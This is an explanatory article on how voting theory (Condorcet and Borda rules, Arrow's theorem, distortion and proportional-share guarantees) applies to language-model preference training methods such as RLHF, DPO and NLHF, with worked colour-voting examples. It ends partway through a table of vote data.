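# Majority and Condorcet Guarantees in Language-Model Preference Training

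## Voting rules and preference training: the background

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which developers use people's comparisons of answers to change how the model responds. Annotators read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Annotators often disagree, but training produces one model, so the procedure must resolve their disagreements, whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so.

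Voting theory, also known as social choice theory, is the mathematical study of voting rules. It dates to the eighteenth century, when Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about who should win an election with more than two candidates. Condorcet held that a candidate who beats every other candidate in a head-to-head vote should win. Researchers now ask whether and when preference training meets a requirement of this kind, which depends on details of the training procedure.

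### How a model learns from comparisons

Researchers first applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a loop with three parts. A policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) produces behaviour, a person compares pairs of short segments of that behaviour, and a second network learns from the comparisons to predict a reward, which a standard algorithm then trains the policy to increase. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same idea to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT, which is still the usual textbook case of RLHF.

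For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y given a prompt x. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on about 13,000 prompts paired with human-written examples of good answers. The resulting model, before any preference training, is the reference policy π_ref.

The researchers then sampled between four and nine answers to each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. About 40 contractors ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. They agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. This figure alone does not distinguish carelessness from real differences of opinion, but it does show that conflicting labels are a normal part of the data.

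The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as a popular choice for this purpose. Write P(y over y′) for the pairwise preference probability, the share of the population that prefers answer y to answer y′ on a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets

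P(y over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of one point means that 73 per cent of people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. To fit the network, the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, that is, the scores that maximise the log-likelihood

Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

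where the sum runs over all comparisons and y_w and y_l are the winner and the loser of each. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every answer's score on a prompt changes nothing.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single score for each answer, and that two annotators who choose differently do so by chance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noise around a common truth. The assumption may be harmless when annotators judge whether a summary is accurate, but it is a stronger claim when they judge how an assistant should talk about religion.

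In the last step the model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 in the InstructGPT work), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The objective has two terms:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)).

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers that π generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the new policy matches the reference policy and grows as the two move apart. The number β sets the price of moving. (Conventions differ: Halpern and colleagues put their β in the denominator, so that a large value means a weak penalty.)

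The penalty has practical reasons behind it. The reward model has seen only answers like those the reference policy produces, and its scores become unreliable further away. Without a penalty the optimiser can drift towards answers that score well and that people would dislike. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. They also give the exact solution of the objective, for a policy free to take any form:

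π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Under this formula, preference training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its score. If one answer scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its odds over the other by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. In both cases, the result still depends on the starting probabilities.

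Two later methods change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimization (DPO), proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, replacing the score in the Bradley-Terry likelihood with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). This combines reward fitting and reinforcement learning into one fitting problem and removes the need to sample new answers during training.

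Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) in a paper of that name. NLHF replaces the score with a preference model, a network that takes two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training then moves the policy towards the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred answer.

Preference training is now only one part of what happens after pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revision dated November 2026) places it between two other stages. Instruction tuning comes first and teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning comes last and uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Leading developers run many rounds of these stages, and some train several specialised models and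 then merge their skills into one model.

### Five people and three answers

Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the possible answers, or candidates, are red, green and blue. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), two of five people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Together, the five rankings form the preference profile. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a decision. The decision may be a single winner, a full ranking of the candidates, or a probability for each candidate.

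The five people each vote on the three possible pairs of answers. Each cell below shows how many people prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| | over red | over green | over blue | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |

Blue beats red and green by 3 to 2 each, and red beats green by 5 to 0. The pairwise preference probability P(blue over red) is therefore 0.6. The margin of blue over red is the share preferring blue minus the share preferring red, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The margin of red over green is 1, the largest possible.

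Blue is the majority winner because more than half of the people rank it first. It is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats each other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote. A majority winner is always a Condorcet winner, but a Condorcet winner may not be a majority winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which only six people rank the Condorcet winner first. That candidate still beats the others by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7.

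Borda's method picks red instead. It adds up each candidate's votes across all the pairwise contests, which gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2. The Borda score expresses these totals as an average share of the votes against the other candidates, which is 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. Red leads because all five people put it above green, while only three put blue above green, and those two extra votes outweigh red's loss to blue. Without green, blue wins by Borda's count as well, 3 to 2.

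Voting theorists have not settled whether red or blue should win. One argument for red is that nobody ranks it last, whereas two people out of five rank blue last. But if the group chose red, a majority would vote to replace it with blue, which is an argument for blue.

The example also shows how the Bradley-Terry model can fail to describe a population. For blue to take 60 per cent of the votes against both red and green, its score must be about 0.41 higher than each of theirs. Red and green would then have equal scores, and the model would predict an even split between them, but the actual vote is 5 to 0. No three scores reproduce the table, so the fitted scores can only approximate it. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda scores.

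Some profiles have no Condorcet winner at all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give one with three voters:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each of these majorities is 2 to 1, and together they form a Condorcet cycle. Each person's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. The Borda count doesn't break the cycle, since each colour gets three points. A reward model cannot represent the cycle because it gives each colour a single score, and if red scores above blue and blue above green, then red scores above green.

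Voting theory has several terms for what a rule should do in cases like these.

- **Condorcet consistency** is the property of always selecting the Condorcet winner when one exists. A consistent rule picks blue in the five-person example, and the property places no demand on the rule when the majorities form a cycle.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** concerns whole rankings. A rule has it if it returns the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority, when such a ranking exists. For the five people that ranking is blue, red, green.
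- **Pareto optimality** is much weaker. It requires a rule to rank one answer above another whenever every annotator does, which for the five people means only that red must come above green.
- **The Smith set** is the smallest nonempty set of answers each of which beats every answer outside the set by majority. It contains blue alone in the five-person example and all three colours in the cycle.
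- **The Copeland score** of an answer is the number of other candidates that it beats by majority: two for blue, one for red and none for green among the five people, and one for every colour in the cycle.
- **A maximal lottery** is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. For the five people it puts all the probability on blue. For Ana, Bob and Carla it gives each colour one third.

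### What separates training from an election

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a preference-trained language model is literally a voting rule, since training takes in people's preferences and returns a distribution over answers. But the theorems of voting theory assume conditions that training does not provide. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two settings, which differ first in their candidates.

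An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible answers to a prompt are all the texts that the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 texts of a hundred pieces each. Annotators see only a handful, which the developer has sampled from some version of the model, so an answer that majorities would prefer to all others may never come up for comparison. The sample may also contain the same substantive answer in several wordings, so the list of candidates reflects what that model tends to write. Terms such as "Condorcet winner" therefore have a definite meaning only for a stated set of answers.

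Votes are also sparse in preference training. All five people in the colour example vote on every pair, but in training each annotator sees only a small share of the answers, and each answer reaches only a small share of the annotators. If the developer has a single label for blue against red, from one of the five people picked at random, there is a two in five chance that it favours red, although the majority prefers blue. The annotators are also only part of the electorate. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. To test how well preferences carry over within that group, they fitted reward models to the choices of four fifths of the labellers. These models correctly predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the labellers in the training data.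 The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same screening test, so the result is little evidence of how well the preferences carry over to the public at large.

An election settles one question, but a reward model must use one set of parameters to score answers to every prompt, including prompts and answers that no annotator has seen. A change that improves the fit on one prompt can therefore shift the scores on another. Voting theory has no counterpart to this, because the count in one constituency does not alter the count in the next. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) deliberately set this problem aside in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They leave out the links in meaning between answers so that any odd behaviour they find must come from the method of aggregation. Their theorems therefore do not cover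 the errors that a real network adds.

Finally, training returns a distribution that depends on where the model started, whereas an election returns a winner. Holliday and colleagues account for this by defining a voting rule as a function that takes a profile and a reference distribution and returns a new distribution. Condorcet consistency could then require that the Condorcet winner receive all the probability, more than any other answer, or only the largest increase relative to the reference policy. A method may provide one of these guarantees without the others. For example, if the reference policy answers "blue" 1 per cent of the time and the trained model does so 20 per cent of the time, training has strongly favoured "blue", but the model still gives other answers 80 per cent of the time.

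A guarantee can therefore fail at many points between the annotators and the finished model. Labels may be wrong, or too few to show which answer a majority prefers. The choice of which answers to compare affects the count, and so does the loss function that turns comparisons into scores. The reward network may lack the capacity to represent the ranking the data support. Even when the scores are right, the penalty can hold the policy close to a reference policy that rarely gives the winning answer, and reinforcement learning may stop short of the optimum. Some developers replace human annotators with language models that compare answers, called model judges, and the majority in the data may then differ from the majority among people. Any training after the preference stage can change the distribution again.

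## Choosing which guarantee to ask for

Voting theory offers several targets for preference training, and they conflict. Four of them recur in research on language models. For the five people choosing a colour, they recommend these outputs:

| Target | What the model should answer | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority winner | Always blue | Three of the five would vote down any replacement |
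| Borda compromise | Always red | Nobody ranks red last |
| Highest average welfare | Red or blue, depending on how strongly people feel | Large gains and losses should count for more than small ones |
| Proportional shares | Blue 60 per cent of the time, red 40 per cent | Every group gets its answer some of the time |

No target picks green, because all five people prefer red to it. The choice among the other options depends partly on values and partly on what we can learn from comparisons.

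### The Borda and Condorcet dispute

One argument for blue, the Condorcet winner, is that it stays first when a candidate it beats joins or leaves the list. Under the Borda count, adding green to a contest between red and blue moves first place from blue to red, even though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat this as a fault in RLHF, which follows the Borda count. Stability matters for a language model because its list of candidates depends on the developer's sampling.

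A defender of Borda can reply that the votes on green are evidence of how much people care. If the group picks red, the three blue supporters each get an answer one place below their favourite, a total drop of three places. If it picks blue, the two red supporters each get an answer two places below their favourite, a total drop of four. The reply is reasonable, but places are a crude measure of how strongly people prefer one answer to another, because the number of places between two answers depends on which other answers happen to be ranked between them.

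Whether the kind of answer Borda favours is desirable is also disputed. Halpern and colleagues describe it as broadly acceptable, with no subgroup strongly opposed, and note the classic complaint that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. For an assistant that serves everyone, blandness may be worth accepting on some topics and a serious defect on others, such as fiction.

Borda has another advantage among scoring rules, which award points for each place in a ranking. It is the only one that never elects a candidate who loses to every other by majority. This result dates from the 1970s, and *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) builds on it. However, it is no reason to prefer Borda to Condorcet's principle, because Copeland's rule, which satisfies that principle, also never elects such a candidate.

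Borda scores can be used to find a Condorcet winner when one exists. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin against every rival, so its Borda score is always above average. A procedure that repeatedly removes only candidates with below-average scores and then recounts will therefore never remove it. In the colour example, green is removed first, and blue then beats red. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) studies a family of such procedures and proves that a large class of them is Condorcet-consistent.

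*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under strong stochastic transitivity, so populations that meet this condition do not require a choice between the two. The condition implies that if one answer beats another, it also does at least as well against any third answer. Every population that fits the Bradley-Terry model meets it. The five people do not, because blue beats red but gets only 60 per cent of the votes against green, while red gets all of them.

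### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no way of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable demands. Suppose a rule turns every possible collection of individual rankings of at least three alternatives into one complete and transitive group ranking. Suppose also that it ranks x above y whenever everyone does, and that its ordering of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two. Then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one person's strict preferences always become the group's.

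Of these demands, most rules violate the one about pairs, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda's count violates it, as adding green showed. Voting separately on each pair satisfies it, but then Ana, Bob and Carla's votes produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Copeland's rule removes the cycle by ranking all three colours equal, but it also violates independence, because without blue it would rank green above red, as the majority does. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) concludes that any rule based on rankings must let other alternatives influence the ordering of a pair to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

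Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, with annotators as the voters and segments of model output as the alternatives. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers align a model democratically while treating every annotator equally. This conclusion is less precise than Arrow's theorem, which allows both equal treatment and Condorcet consistency. Copeland's rule satisfies both, along with Pareto optimality and a transitive ranking, and fails only independence. Mishra also advises developers to publish their voting rule with the model's other documentation. This advice is sound even without the theorem, since two developers with identical annotators could get different models from different rules.

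Some training methods also fall outside Arrow's assumptions:

- Arrow's rules return a ranking, whereas a language model needs only a distribution over answers. A maximal lottery, for instance, can resolve a cycle without ranking the answers in it.
- Arrow's rules take in rankings alone. If developers knew each person's utilities on a common scale, they could rank answers by average utility. That ranking is transitive, has no dictator, and orders each pair using only the utilities of those two answers.
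- Arrow's rules must cope with every possible profile. If the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, majorities never form a cycle and the majority ranking meets all the other demands.

Each of these alternatives has a problem. Using a distribution requires deciding what the probabilities should be, pairwise labels do not contain utilities, and a developer cannot simply assume that a population with real disagreements fits the Bradley-Terry model.

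Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about private matters. It shows that no rule can cover every profile, respect unanimous preferences, and give at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. Prude's right to refuse rules out Prude reading the book, and Lewd's right to read rules out leaving it unread. Respecting unanimous preferences rules out Lewd reading it, since both would rather Prude did, so no outcome is left.

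Mishra infers that RLHF cannot respect the private preferences of more than one annotator. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, does not produce Sen's conflict, because one of the statements satisfies every condition. The conflict arises only when people care about what others read. Where users care only about their own answers, a model that adapts to each user can respect everyone's preferences. Mishra likewise recommends models aligned to specific groups of users.

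### Average welfare when only comparisons are visible

Average welfare depends on how strongly people prefer one answer to another, which rankings don't record. Suppose each person's utility for an answer ranges from 0 to 1. Blue's three supporters value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, while red's two supporters value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.94 and blue 0.6. Now suppose the rankings stay the same, but blue's supporters value red at only 0.1, and red's supporters value green at 0.9 and blue at 0.8. Blue's average rises to 0.92 and red's falls to 0.46.

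In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much welfare can be lost because of this ignorance. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method attains, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users may get half the average utility that was possible. In the classic version of the problem, where voters report their rankings without error, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion.

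Noise in people's choices makes the problem easier. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows an individual Bradley-Terry model, in which person i picks x over y with probability σ(η(u_i(x) − u_i(y))), where u_i is that person's utility and η is the sharpness of their choices. (They write β for η, but here β is already the penalty for leaving the reference policy.) People who barely prefer one answer choose almost at random, so the votes partly reflect how strongly people feel. With η = 4.6, a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. In the first case above, blue's supporters would pick blue over red only 61 per cent of the time, while red's supporters would pick red 99 per cent of the time. Blue's share of the vote against red falls from 60 per cent to 37 per cent, and red, the better answer on average, becomes the Condorcet winner.

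The main bounds are as follows, with DPO equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion with no penalty | Distortion when tied to the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about η and order η² | Can grow exponentially in η, or without limit |
| NLHF | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any rule, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

"About η/2" approximates the exact value, (η/2)(1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)), which is close to 1 when η is small and 2.34 when η = 4.6. The upper bound for RLHF without a penalty is the square of this value, or about 5.5 when η = 4.6.

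No rule can do better because very different populations can produce the same votes. Take η = 4.6 and a long list of answers. About 2.3 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. When the special answer is compared with another, the first group votes for it almost unanimously, while the much larger second group votes almost at random but leans slightly against it. These effects cancel, so every pair splits evenly. The special answer has an average utility 2.34 times that of any other, but the votes don't reveal which one it is. This argument assumes one comparison per person. With more, a rule might exploit patterns within each person's choices, although the bound still holds for any rule that gives an answer that loses to all others no more than an equal share of the probability.

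NLHF reaches the bound by a short argument. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the relevant range, Gölz and colleagues can show that

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η(L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)), where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2) / η.

The NLHF policy is an equilibrium, so it wins at least half its contests against any permitted rival, including the highest-welfare policy. The left side is therefore at least zero when x comes from the NLHF policy and y from the best policy, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times that of NLHF, which is the exact value given above. The proof for Borda uses the inequality twice, which produces the square.

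Keeping the trained policy close to the reference policy makes RLHF much worse. Gölz and colleagues model the penalty as a limit on the KL divergence and show that the two are equivalent. In their example, almost everyone values answer c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Most of the comparisons involve c, so the reward model fits those closely and fits the rare comparisons between a and b poorly. Because the minority values b so strongly, b gets a slightly higher score than a. This does no harm without the limit, since c scores highest. But if the reference policy almost never gives c, and the limit prevents training from making c much more likely, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b, which almost nobody wants. NLHF compares the permitted policies with one another and keeps its bound.

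This example needs comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether losses can be exponential when the data match those answers. The unbounded result requires the developer to choose the two answers in a pair in a correlated way.

The result unexpectedly supports majority targets on welfare grounds, because NLHF picks the Condorcet winner when one exists and there is no limit on how far the policy can move. This defence depends on the noise in people's choices. If people with a slight preference choose as consistently as people with a strong one, votes carry no information about preference strength, η is effectively infinite, and the guarantee is empty.

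### Answers in proportion to opinion

Average welfare can be high even when some people get nothing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists two complaints about Borda-like training: it can dilute what a large group strongly wants, and it can smooth away rare but important preferences. Majority targets address the first problem but worsen the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a near-tie between two answers in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. If slightly more than half of people prefer the first answer, both RLHF and NLHF without a penalty return it every time, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the output completely.

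Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose that a model should instead turn a 60/40 split of opinion into a 60/40 split of answers. Their axiom, preference matching, requires the rule to return a distribution p whenever p satisfies p(y) / (p(y) + p(y′)) = P(y over y′) for every pair. Such a p exists if and only if the population fits the Bradley-Terry model, and p(y) is then proportional to e^(r(y)), where r is the fitted reward.

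RLHF can match the split in opinion, but only with the right penalty weight β. Suppose opinion splits 60/40 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. Training with β = 1 then returns 60/40, but β = 0.1 returns 98/2. NLHF-style games cannot achieve matching in general.

The five people's votes do not fit that model, so no distribution matches them. In such cases, Xiao and colleagues divide the annotators into groups whose preferences do fit, match each group separately, and average the results weighted by group size. They prove that the result is the same however the groups are drawn. For the five people, this method gives blue 60 per cent and red 40 per cent. Reward learning does not satisfy this stronger axiom.

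Pairwise data are not enough to determine how many people rank each answer first. Suppose there are three answers, red, green and blue, and half of a population ranks red over green over blue while the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly in a second population, where half rank green over red over blue and the other half reverse that order. Yet green is nobody's favourite in the first population and is the favourite of half the people in the second.

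Kim and colleagues work around this with an upper bound on the share of people who rank each answer first. Let u(y) be the smallest share of votes that y wins against any rival. The people who rank y first always vote for it, so their share cannot exceed u(y). The method gives each answer a probability proportional to u(y). For the five people, u is 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the output matches the true shares. In the two populations that no pairwise method can tell apart, it gives each colour one third, so a group that makes up half the population gets only two thirds of its proportional share. No method based on pairwise votes can guarantee more than that for three answers.

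Their fairness axiom requires every answer's probability to be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. Strict Condorcet consistency violates this axiom because it gives the winner all the probability, leaving none for the answers other groups rank first. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting s and make the probability of y proportional to u(y) · e^(s · u(y)). For the five people, the method selects blue 60 per cent of the time at s = 0 and 92 per cent at s = 10. As s grows without limit, the probability of selecting the Condorcet winner, when there is one, approaches 1.

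In a test of the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and NLHF won about 78 and 77 per cent of contests against a randomly chosen film, but left at least one group of people who shared a first choice with no representation. At s = 0 the new method won 60 per cent, and every group got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. It was also harder to manipulate.

When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, proportional training lowered the win rate relative to DPO much more in one test than in another. On invented questions about favourite colours, the proportionally trained model won 62 per cent of contests against the original model, compared with 86 per cent for DPO. On general instructions where simulated users wanted different styles, it won 84 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for DPO, and the worst-served group's fraction of its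 proportional share rose from 0.38 to 0.50. The researchers used another model to classify the answers in this second test, which adds noise, so the small drop there is weaker evidence than the large drop with colours.

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, avoid choosing between groups by having the model draw k answers and letting the user take the best. They prove that, under a suitable policy, a random user finds at least one of the k answers as good as a rival's single answer with probability at least k/(k + 1), which is the best possible guarantee in general. This is two thirds with two answers and 90 per cent with nine.

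The policy comes from a game with k + 1 players, each of whom tries to produce an answer that a user prefers to the other k. If all the players use the same policy, none can expect to win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time, and at equilibrium no player can win more often by switching to another policy.

NLHF does not benefit from extra draws when a Condorcet winner exists, because it repeats the same answer. For the five people it offers blue every time, so red's two supporters would prefer a rival that answered "red". Its guarantee stays at 60 per cent for any number of draws k, and Cai and Zheng construct populations where it stays close to 50 per cent. Two independent draws from the 60/40 mix are at least as good as any single rival for about 86 per cent of users on average. Offering several answers suits drafting a message or choosing a picture. It is less useful when an agent has to take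 one action or when users want a single reply.

### The majoritarian reply

A majoritarian can object that mixing answers does not match each answer to the users who want it. Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer blue and the other 40 per cent all prefer one other colour. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions without knowing who is asking, a user gets their favourite colour with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Always answering "blue" raises this to 0.6. More generally, the average welfare from a fixed mix is a weighted average of the welfare from each answer, so it can never exceed that of the best single answer. The case for proportional output must therefore rest on fairness between groups, or on users being able to choose among several sampled answers.

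Mixing also reproduces annotators' mistakes. If 10 per cent of annotators mark a false answer as better because they read carelessly, preference matching gives that answer 10 per cent of the time, while a majority target discards it.

The complaint about minorities applies to any method that settles on one answer for everybody, since someone is always left out. Always answering "red" leaves out three people instead of two. A model with information about its users can give them different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the welfare bound of Gölz and colleagues to groups of users. Their algorithm learns a policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and achieves the same distortion bound for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison per person.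 Where nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the limit on KL divergence allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The developer must name the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them. The bound improves only if membership gives the model information about taste.

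The majoritarian reply is most convincing where disagreement comes from error and least convincing where it comes from taste or values. A developer could reasonably want majority answers to factual questions and varied or personal answers to questions about colours. But a standard preference dataset does not record whether a split vote comes from error or from differences in taste or values.

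## Finding out whether a majority-preferred answer exists

Condorcet consistency constrains a rule only when a Condorcet winner exists, so its value for a language model depends on how often people's preferences over a set of answers produce one.

### Cycles and missing winners

A set of answers can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana, Bob and Carla, whose votes on red, blue and green form a cycle, also consider yellow. Ana and Bob rank it first, Carla ranks it last, and nobody changes their order for the other three colours. Yellow beats each of the others by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner, even though red still beats blue, blue still beats green, and green still beats red.

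If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, the majority preferences must contain a cycle. Every answer loses to some other answer, so we can start with any answer and keep moving to one that beats it. Because the list is finite, we eventually return to an answer we have already passed, which completes a cycle. With only three answers, a cycle also rules out a Condorcet winner, because it includes all three, so each loses to another.

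The distinction matters for a theorem that Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Without ties, some reward model can reproduce every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The model only has to give the answer that the majority prefers a higher score, and the size of the lead need not match the size of the majority. Without a cycle, the majorities form a complete ranking, and scores can follow it. No scores can follow a cycle, as Ana, Bob and Carla's votes showed.

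Checking answers three at a time is enough to detect a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same reasoning reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three answers.

The theorem concerns whether suitable scores exist, but RLHF may not find them even when they do. The five people's majorities contain no cycle, and scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would reproduce them all. The Bradley-Terry fit still puts red first, because it also depends on the sizes of the majorities. In the yellow example, no scores can reproduce the cycle among the other colours. But yellow gets 6 votes in the Borda count and the others get 4 each, so a reward model that ranks answers by Borda count would still put yellow, the Condorcet winner, first. A cycle is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient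 for reward training to miss the Condorcet winner.

### What random rankings predict

Three answers can be ranked in six ways, so a population's opinion can be described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues drew these shares at random and found that about 6 per cent of the resulting populations had cyclic majority preferences. Real populations may be distributed differently, so cycles may be more or less common among them.

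For longer lists, they assume that each labeller independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With n answers and at least three labellers, the chance of a cycle is then at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A rough calculation shows why it rises so fast. Divide 64 answers into 21 separate groups of three, with one left over. Three labellers produce a cycle within any given group with probability 1/18, and the groups are independent of one another. The chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)^21, or about 30 per cent. The chance of no cycle anywhere is much lower, since 64 answers contain 41,664 possible triples.

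The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls more slowly as the number of answers, n, grows. Liu and colleagues show that, leaving out logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), where m is the number of labellers and ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three labellers the rate is 1/√n, so four times as many answers halve the chance. With many labellers the rate is close to 1/n.

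A cruder model, in which a separate coin toss decides each majority among N answers, makes it easy to compare the chance of no cycle with the chance of a Condorcet winner. According to the web page *Condorcet cycles*, the first is N! / 2^(N(N−1)/2) and the second is N / 2^(N−1). For four answers, these are 37.5 and 50 per cent. For ten, they are about one in ten million and 2 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also relax the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. Each answer i gets a weight λ_i, and a labeller builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, a cycle still becomes almost certain as the list grows, and a winner still becomes unlikely. The result about winners holds even if a minority of the panel, such as one labeller in five, has arbitrary preferences.

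In this model, however, a random labeller prefers answer i to answer j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with score log λ_i. If the weights all differ, a large enough population has no cycles. The cycles appear because a small panel is judging many answers of nearly equal weight, so we can learn little from them about the public the panel came from.

Sparse labels can create a cycle in the colour example too. Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair, choosing one of the five people at random each time. The labels favour blue over red with probability 0.6, red over green with certainty, and green over blue with probability 0.4. All three occur together 24 per cent of the time, creating a cycle that does not exist in the five people's majorities. *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) says that carelessness and chance can similarly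 produce a cycle in an election when the wider electorate has none. In its simulations with ten candidates, cycles virtually disappear once there are 10,000 voters.

### Winners in human votes

Real opinions are also correlated, which random rankings ignore. Suppose the answers to a prompt differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked. If the number of people is odd, the favourite answer of the person with the median ideal length is always a Condorcet winner. Actual answers also differ in tone, accuracy and much else, so a Condorcet winner is no longer guaranteed, though preferences may keep some of this structure.

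Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked votes:

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6 per cent |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7 per cent |
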